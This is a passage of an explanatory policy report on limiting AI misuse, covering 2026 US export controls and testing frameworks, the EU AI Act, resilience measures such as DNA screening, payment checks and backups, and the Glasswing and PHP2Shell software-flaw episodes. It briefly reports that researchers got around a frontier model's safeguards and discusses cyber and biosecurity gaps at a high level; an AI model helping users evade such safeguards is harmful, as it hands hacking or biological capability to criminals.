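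Restrictions that delay criminals' access to new models reduce the hazard while AI is improving, even if the delay is short. If the number of AI-assisted attacks would double every year with criminals always using the newest models, keeping them six months behind would mean about 29% fewer attacks at any given time, and keeping them four months behind would mean about 21% fewer. This reduction would last as long as the growth continued. If AI progress stopped, criminals would catch up within months and the benefit would end.

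A lag is less reassuring for a capability that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misuses it. It only postpones the danger unless people use the extra months to prepare.

### What governments did in 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told US agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. That part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

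Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The company's statement, in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), links the decision to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By 1 July the government had lifted the controls. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5, while Mythos 5 returned to US organisations first.

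The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly remove a model that runs on its developer's computers. But the removal was imprecise, because a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans, including any who were using the models for defence. A licence rule that gave companies time to verify their customers would do less damage but would take longer to work.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without a formal order. The company said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, as quoted in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk consultancy RANE. RANE warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

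The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion earlier, in June. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. Both views could be right, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may agree to a request that no court would enforce.

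The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework.

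Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether officials are reducing a hazard or rewarding a friendly company. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to create that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

These measures also leave a large gap, because the framework did not cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Congress or the administration could try to include them, but Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to do so. Unless open models are covered, US restrictions on closed models may keep a hacking ability from criminals only until open models catch up, which on current evidence takes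 several months.

The European Union has a firmer legal basis. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to make it take a request for changes seriously.

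The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers, and they have limits. Restricting a model's sale in Europe would not necessarily prevent its developer from training or testing it in California. Once a company has published a model's weights, the threat of a fine could only discourage it from publishing the next model's.

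## What do resilience and defensive measures achieve?

Even after criminals have downloaded a capable model, governments, companies and households can make it less useful for crime and limit the damage it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues, calls this adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing who has it.

### A phishing attack from start to finish

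Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability (development), other people get access to it (diffusion), and someone uses it in a way that could do harm (use). If the attempt succeeds, it causes an initial harm, which then has wider effects (impact). Capability restrictions act on development and diffusion, while avoidance, defence and remedy act on the later steps.

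Their running example is spear phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails tailored to particular people. The table follows an attack on an arms manufacturer and adds the part of the risk that each measure mainly reduces.

| Step | What happens | Possible measures | Part of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing emails | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Hazard |
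| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to the model | Ban customers who misuse it | Hazard |
| Use | The criminal writes to the manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: keep staff contact details private, prosecute offenders | Exposure, or hazard for prosecution |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal opens secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, limit who can open the files | Mostly vulnerability |
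| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones, discourage experts from working for the buyer | Vulnerability |

Avoidance can lower exposure or hazard, depending on the measure. Hiding contact details lowers exposure by putting staff out of the criminal's reach. A credible threat of prison lowers the hazard by making attacks rarer, even though the model is as capable as before.

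Some invented numbers show how the measures combine. Suppose a gang finds the addresses of 1,000 employees and emails each of them once. Half the emails get past the spam filter, and 4% of the people who receive one give away their password, so the gang gets 20 passwords. One employee in ten can open the secret files, so two of the passwords open them. At £10 million per leak, the expected loss is £20 million.

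The company then hides 400 of the addresses, buys a filter that stops 80% of the emails, lets only 2% of staff open the files, and plants false documents that halve the cost of a leak. The expected loss falls to about £480,000. Limiting access to the files reduces the loss the most. It would cut the loss to £4 million by itself, although it has nothing to do with AI or email. If the gang responded by having the model write ten different emails to each person, the loss would rise to about £4.6 million.

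Training a model not to write phishing emails often fails, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Each task in the attack, such as reading public profiles or writing a persuasive message, is innocent by itself. Only the attacker's own program combines them, so the model cannot distinguish phishing from marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be "downstream" of the model, in email filters, web browsers and operating systems. They accept that refusals deter casual offenders. Their argument is also weaker for requests with few innocent uses, such as making a nude image of a real person.

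Bernardi's blog post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives road safety as a precedent. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped reduce deaths from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. But some improvements, such as crumple zones, changed the car itself, so they are more like making AI models safer than adapting to them. AI risks can also involve adversaries who look for ways around new defences, which road safety mostly does not.

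### Evidence from before AI

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, keep working during it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. They find little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work in an AI context. Some, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage.

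Most of the evidence therefore comes from older threats, and it is hard to judge how much difference AI makes. The answer varies between DNA screening, fraud controls and backups.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus might need to do the same, so screening orders could stop an attack even after an AI model had given them all the help it could. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, screening is avoidance because it denies the attacker a resource. It lowers the hazard by making attacks rarer, but leaves people just as exposed and vulnerable if one succeeds.

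Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and similar companies usually screen orders by comparing each one with lists of pathogen and toxin sequences, according to *CRC-Screen* (2026), a paper that proposes a new screening method. They pass any matches to human reviewers and sometimes ask the customer for further assurances.

The companies pay for this screening and presumably pass some of the cost on to their customers. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, ten of which are dangerous, and the software flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would have to check about 10,000 harmless orders to find the ten dangerous ones. At £50 per review, that would cost about £500,000 a year, or 50p per order. This is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic, but a company that skips screening still saves money and delivers faster.

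That may be one reason several large suppliers want screening to be compulsory. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the US bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. Suppliers would also have to guard against buyers who split an order between companies, as Rocco explains in *ARI endorses bipartisan legislation to screen gene synthesis orders*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the rules would cover every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and simulated attacks to check compliance. California's Assembly Bill 1864 has similar aims, but an opinion article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity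 to the Honor System*, warns that buyers could easily get round a patchwork of state rules.

Researchers have tested screening more directly than most resilience measures, with mixed results. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins on a computer, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the redesigned proteins, so they could not say how many would have been dangerous.

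Detecting 97% of dangerous designs is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each of 20 attempts has an independent 3% chance of getting through, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Checking who customers are and warning other suppliers about suspicious ones may therefore matter as much as better software.

Biology is one area where attackers might gain from AI faster than defenders do. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Defenders also have to monitor more than one source of DNA. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench bypass suppliers' checks. It recommends building tamper-resistant screening into the machines and repeatedly testing all screening against AI-designed sequences.

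Nobody knows how many attackers screening has stopped or discouraged. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government prepares a broader system. Screening is still good value because it is cheap and also works against attackers who have never used AI.

### Checking identities and payments

In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about HK$200 million (£20 million) after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues.

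Login checks and payment checks could reduce such losses. Login checks test whether the person using an account is its owner, and payment checks test whether the owner should send the money. Employers and banks run both and usually pay for them.

The best-known login check is multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code sent by text message or a physical security key. The evidence for it is much stronger than for most resilience measures. In 2019 Google reported that text-message codes had stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of attacks aimed at particular people, while security keys had stopped all attacks of both kinds.

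The gap between 96% and 76% matters because AI makes it easy to tailor an attack. If criminals turned 1,000 bulk attacks into targeted ones, and the AI-written versions worked as well as those in the study, the number getting past text-message codes would rise from 40 to 240. Employers who gave staff security keys would avoid most of that increase, but they would have to pay for the keys and for replacing lost ones.

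Login checks would not have helped Arup, because its own employee made the payments. The company could have required a second person to approve large transfers after calling the executive back on a number already on file. A callback doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a face or voice is fake, so it should keep working as fakes improve, whereas detection software has to improve as quickly as the software that makes the fakes.

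The cost of fraud can also fall on someone other than the victim. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people tricked into sending money to a fraudster's UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms this is a remedy, but it also strengthens defence, because a bank that lets criminals open accounts now has to pay for some of the resulting losses.

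The rules do not cover large companies such as Arup, and they do not make the AI developer or the social network where a scam began pay anything. Some customers may also become less careful if they expect a refund. There is little public evidence on how well login or payment checks stop current AI-assisted fraud, so support for them is based mostly on how they work and on results from before 2024.

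### Backups and recovery plans

In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Ireland's public health service, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. The attackers released the key within a week, but staff took until September to restore every server. An independent review found that the service had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. Without the key, it might have lost a lot of data.

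An offline backup is a copy of data that nobody can reach through the network. It works equally well whether a person or an AI model wrote the malicious software, so evidence from before AI is more relevant to backups than to phishing. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, the median cost of recovering from a ransomware attack was $375,000 for organisations whose backups survived and $3 million for those whose backups the criminals had reached. Backups probably don't explain the whole difference, because organisations with good backups may be better run in other ways. Sophos also sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason for caution about its figures.

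Hospitals usually pay for their own backups, but other people share the benefit. When one hospital closes its emergency department, ambulances take its patients to another hospital. A hospital that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on backups. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same point about resilience in general.

Backups cannot stop criminals from publishing records they have already stolen. Recovery also depends on services the hospital does not run. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend backup power for hospitals and drills in restarting the electricity grid, as well as plans for repairing computers.

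AI could make recovery harder by increasing the number of simultaneous victims. Suppose a national team can restore five hospitals a month. If an attack disabled 60, the last would wait a year to reopen, even if every hospital had perfect backups. Governments need to know how many simultaneous attacks their repair teams could handle, which they can't learn from a drill at one hospital.

Organisations that rely on AI also need a fallback for when the AI is unavailable. When export controls led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, customers lost access even though no attack had occurred. A second supplier would have solved the problem for some. Others would have needed staff who could still do the work without AI. It is harder to check whether people have kept a skill than whether a file can be restored.

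### How much should resilience replace restriction?

Nearly everyone in this debate supports better backups. The disagreement is about whether governments should also try to limit who has powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject most such limits, including licences for building powerful models and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, so controls would have to become ever stricter to keep working. They also argue that if controls did work, many products would depend on a few models, and one flaw could affect them all. They compare this risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

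They also think that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can test their own systems first and fix the flaws they find. That is plausible for a large software company, but a small hospital may have nobody to run the tests or install the fixes. Software patching in 2026 is the hardest test of this argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies by how they would fare if their own view of AI is wrong. They think it makes sense either way to develop early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and hire technical experts into government. But they favour more competition and open models, and concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. A reader who thinks uncontrollable AI is fairly likely could therefore accept most of their programme and still reject this part,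 especially since nobody can recall an open model once it has been released.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They want "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes making AI systems follow human intentions, and they consider resilience its most neglected part. They also want to reform institutions rather than just protect them. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, they think governments should ask whether clinical trials can become faster too. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

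Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). This means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software, more than technologies that help attackers. Buterin takes the danger from superintelligence more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin suggested supplementing these defences by making developers and users legally liable for harm and, if that was not enough, by creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

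*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that OpenAI launched in May 2026 to support "defensive acceleration" in biology. The programme gives vetted developers and US government partners access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model. It counts as resilience because it helps people prepare for outbreaks, but it also relies on restricting access, since defenders gain an advantage only while attackers lack an equally good model.

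### What funders have promised

The largest promise is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The money is for AI resilience and a programme on life sciences and curing diseases, according to the foundation's statement, *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Zaremba. The statement gives no split, and the foundation promises the money only "in the years ahead". An Associated Press story in Newsday had earlier noted the lack of a timetable. Some reports, including Woollaston (2026), *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, describe the $25 billion simply as money for resilience.

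Zaremba gives a firmer figure, reporting that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of $25 billion. It also expected to spend over $1 billion across several programmes within a year. The resilience work covers biology, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. Work on model safety changes the AI itself, so Bernardi and colleagues would not count it as adaptation. In cybersecurity, the foundation plans to help organisations that cannot afford good defences, the ones private spending is least likely to reach.

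OpenAI the company separately committed $1 billion to cyberdefence in September 2026. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the commitment as subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools. The offer also includes training and technical help, and starts with operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This could be very useful to a water company with skilled staff and no budget for AI. A hospital that needs new computers or another technician would still need money for them, and may come to depend on the supplier once the subsidy ends.

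Public funding for AI resilience has been modest. The *International AI Safety Report* lists seed grants from the UK's AI Security Institute of up to £200,000 each and £4 million in total. It contrasts known spending on resilience with the $500 billion over four years pledged to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because ordinary spending on hospitals, policing and cybersecurity also makes countries more resilient to AI, even though it is not labelled as AI resilience funding.

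The same label can also refer to different things. Woollaston received views from more than 50 experts, who could not agree on what "AI resilience" means. A backup company uses it for restoring files that an AI agent has deleted, while a compliance team uses it for records to show a regulator. A government that sets a spending target for resilience would need to say which of these it means to fund.

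### Who should pay?

Critics of resilience object that it shifts the burden of AI risk, and the blame, from the companies that build AI to the people it harms. For example, criminals might use a new model to attack a hospital that had paid for its own defences. Investigators might then blame the hospital for having poor backups and never ask why the developer released the model.

The worry about cost is well founded. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create, so they have limited reason to invest in resilience. But one can argue for resilience without excusing developers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the main responsibility for preventing accidents to developers and the companies that deploy AI. They point out that unsafe competition was once common in meatpacking, mining and steamboats, and that it ends when regulation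 makes companies bear the costs of poor safety.

Legal liability would let victims claim compensation from a careless developer. It works best when the cause is clear. A hospital that loses its records after someone opens a phishing email may never learn whether a model wrote the email, or which one. A small developer may also be unable to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor add that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

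Governments can charge AI companies a levy without proving who caused what harm. A 1% levy on £20 billion of yearly AI sales would take five years to raise the £1 billion that 5,000 hospitals needed for their defences in the earlier example. The UK already charges larger banks and other firms a levy to help pay for the fight against economic crime. But careful and careless developers would pay the same rate unless officials could measure how careful each one is, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales to charge.

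Public funding is the quickest way to reach hospitals that cannot pay, but taxpayers then cover costs that developers helped to create. Public funding is easiest to justify for weaknesses that existed before the threat, such as the outdated software hospitals were running long before criminals had AI. Governments that put off replacing that software share the responsibility. A reasonable division might use taxes to fix those older weaknesses, a levy to cover the costs AI adds, and liability when a victim can show that a particular developer was careless.

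### Staff, incident reports and public recovery

Money does little if nobody has the time or skill to spend it well. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this, which depends on institutions more than on any particular defence.

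Staffing limits how fast the cycle can run. If a regulator had ten inspectors, and each could assess one hospital's defences a month, checking 500 hospitals would take more than four years. Open-weight models have lately matched the hacking ability of the best closed models in less than a year, so the first assessments would be badly out of date before the last were finished. The regulator could hire more people, let hospitals test themselves and inspect a random sample, or start with the hospitals whose failure would hurt the most patients.

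Incident reports help regulators choose defensive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI, and note that the AI Incident Database draws on news stories, which cover some kinds of incident far more than others. However, developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU AI Office.

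Researchers have begun to give resilience more weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience one of four main areas of research, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its priorities include DNA screening and shared reports of serious cyber incidents. The contributors, more than 100 people from 13 countries, also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that better incentives to use those methods may sometimes achieve more than new research.

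Some recovery depends on law rather than technology. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a government could rerun an election if there were strong evidence that AI-generated lies had distorted it, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections for other reasons. Someone would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a losing party could abuse a low standard. Parliaments would do better to set that standard before a disputed vote, while no one knows which side it will help.

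## Can restriction buy time for defence? The case of software flaws in 2026

A restriction of only a few months can still be useful if defenders use the time to repair what attackers would otherwise exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld from the public a model that was unusually good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. In October flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, caused a worldwide emergency that tested how quickly defenders could act.

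### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this kind of delay an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. Toner finds some of their ideas promising for limiting who can train the most capable models, because training them takes enormous computing clusters. But these ideas work badly for restricting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling.

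Toner therefore supports short delays but not permanent denial, and suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by postponing wide release, or researchers could do so by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. The argument covers misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control.

The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they fix a share m of the remaining unpatched systems every month. After t months, the share still open to attack is:

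Share still open = (1 − m)^t

If defenders patch 10% of the remaining open systems each month, 53% are still open after six months, compared with 18% if they patch 25% a month. At the slower rate, they would need more than 16 months to get down to 18%, so the faster patching is worth about ten extra months of restriction. If nobody patches, every system stays open however long the restriction lasts. Restriction and patching can therefore make each other more valuable, unlike the measures in the formula, which made each other less valuable.

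Before users can install a fix, someone also has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then have to write the fix. A model that speeds up only finding flaws leaves more of them waiting to be confirmed, reported and fixed.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, saying that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The project's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

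By 22 May about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company added that progress had once depended on finding flaws, but now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that new AI models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

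Repairs were much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) found that by early June, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. About three months later VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's ledger, which listed 202 flaws as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. Fewer than 10% of the project's findings had reached a maintainer.

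If the two counts are comparable, maintainers fixed about 35 flaws a month over the summer, while the number waiting for a fix grew from about 1,500 to about 2,100. At that rate, clearing the queue would take five years even if nobody reported another flaw. The ledger may understate progress, because partners also used the model on their own software and could fix the flaws they found there without reporting them to an outside maintainer.

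In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But withholding them also prevents outsiders from checking how many of the flaws are serious.

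### How big was the jump in capability?

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and separated finding a flaw from exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Its practical advantage in finding them was unclear, because organisations had also started spending much more on the search. A company that searched ten times as much code would probably find more flaws even with an older model.

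Tests by the UK government are consistent with this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. AI models' cyber abilities were already improving rapidly before Mythos.

The seven-month figure is a rough estimate of how long the buffer could last. If other developers stayed on the earlier trend, then in about November 2026 they would match Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, and open-weight models would follow some months later.

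Anthropic released a similar model sooner than that, launching Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch because of export controls and returned in July.

If the release had given everyone the full hacking ability, the buffer would have been very short. After two months, 81% of systems are still unpatched if defenders patch 10% of the remaining ones each month, and 56% if they patch 25%. The safeguards were meant to extend the buffer by keeping the hacking ability from criminals while other customers used the model, so the buffer's actual length depended on how well the safeguards worked.

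### Two old flaws in PHP

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a 2024 audit had already found signs of one of the two flaws that caused the October emergency. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix. Some options might have broken existing websites or required changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody knew how to take over a server using the flaw, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy, so work stopped and restarted for months.

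AI changed their priorities by showing that the danger was real. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits. In August, an outside review by AI companies finally raised the alarm. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security.

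The ability to build exploits, which Epoch AI had found to be the clearest improvement in Mythos, therefore also helped defenders, because it led maintainers to repair a flaw they already knew about. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that the researchers had used OpenAI and Google models, so the episode provides little evidence about Glasswing.

The PHP Foundation planned to publish the fixes on 21 October and asked those who knew about the flaws to keep them secret until then. This embargo was itself a small adaptation buffer, and it failed before that date. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes a leak by someone who did not know about the restriction. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the foundation also accused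 the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo.

At least one attacker seems to have known even earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security team, which recorded an attempted attack on a decoy server on 17 October and could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Amazon saw several more attempts in the hours before the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly afterwards. Attackers can study a published fix to work out what it repairs, so defenders have to install it before attackers can use what they learn.

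### Taking websites offline

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access. This reduced exposure, because an attacker cannot break into a server they cannot reach. Taking a site offline works before a fix exists and without any understanding of the flaw, but it also keeps out everyone else. A news site can probably close for an afternoon without much harm, while a hospital that closed its appointment system for as long might harm patients.

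Some advisers suggested blocking the kind of file upload that the attack used, as an easier way to reduce exposure. A PHP developer warned that only an update would really solve the problem.

The update reached some sites quickly because they shared a supplier. DreamHost, a web hosting company, applied the fixes across its entire network, so its customers did not have to install them themselves. Other sites had no official fix to install. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed releases for four versions of PHP, but none for version 8.1 or older.

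A delay achieves less when some systems have no fix. Suppose 20% have none, and each month administrators patch 25% of the fixable systems that are still open. After six months, 34% of all systems are still open, compared with 18% if every system had a fix. After that, even a much longer delay would achieve little unless the owners of the unfixable systems replaced the old software or took it off the internet.

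### The attacks that followed

By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), based on the company's network of decoy systems, had recorded 209,276 attempted attacks from 414 internet addresses but only two successes. This success rate of about 1 in 100,000 doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary website, because one attacker can try the same decoy many times and some of the attack code did not work. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* likewise describes a real threat that had not produced the feared wave of break-ins.

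A few attackers did serious damage. The security company Dream found a campaign that broke into about two dozen firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. The attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet and narrowed them to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Most of the break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fixes came out. The attacker customised the exploit for one type of firewall and combined it with a second flaw to gain full control.

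Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports evidence that the attacker used AI tools, including Chinese models, and gained lasting access to a US government organisation's internal network. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes an attack on a European government body in which intruders reached password data and the secrets behind its login codes.

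On 22 of the firewalls, the attacker did nothing except leave a hidden way back in. Installing the PHP update later would not remove it. Some administrators patched after the break-in, so officials who count patched systems will overestimate how many are safe.

Technical difficulty probably prevented many other attacks. In a video that Tsai cites, the computer scientist Steve Bagley explained that an attacker has to reach the same slot on a server repeatedly, which is hard on a busy site because other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Sanabria, a security practitioner, judged on 26 October that the publicly available exploits did not work and that defenders had been lucky so far. Calif and another company, Trail of Bits, apparently had working exploits but did not publish them.

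In December Irei was still asking whether the response had been an overreaction. The low number of break-ins alone cannot settle this, because either a harmless flaw or a successful response would explain it. Officials could learn more by comparing sites that patched on the first day with similar sites that waited a week, counting hidden break-ins as well as visible damage.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

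Patching removes one known flaw at a time, so a better model may find others in the same program. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. On 22 October Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to repair flaws it had found.

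Proofs can cover far more cases than testing. A program that reads eight bytes of input can receive about 18 billion billion inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A proof can cover all of them without running the program. Writing such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

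The new proofs cover only the properties that someone has specified. For one library, they show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. GreyNoise classifies attacks on one of the PHP flaws as memory corruption, so proofs of this kind could help prevent similar emergencies. They would not stop a criminal who has stolen an employee's password. Developers need to repeat the checks when they change the code, but a proof, unlike a restriction, keeps its value when criminals get a better model.

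### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in 2026

The table sorts the main actions by the part of the risk they changed. Patching counts as reducing vulnerability because an attacker can still reach a patched server but can no longer use the flaw.

| Action | Part of the risk | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | Hazard | Lower while other models lag behind |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | Hazard | Higher if users get round the safeguards |
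| Glasswing partners and maintainers fix flaws | Vulnerability | Lower once users install the fixes |
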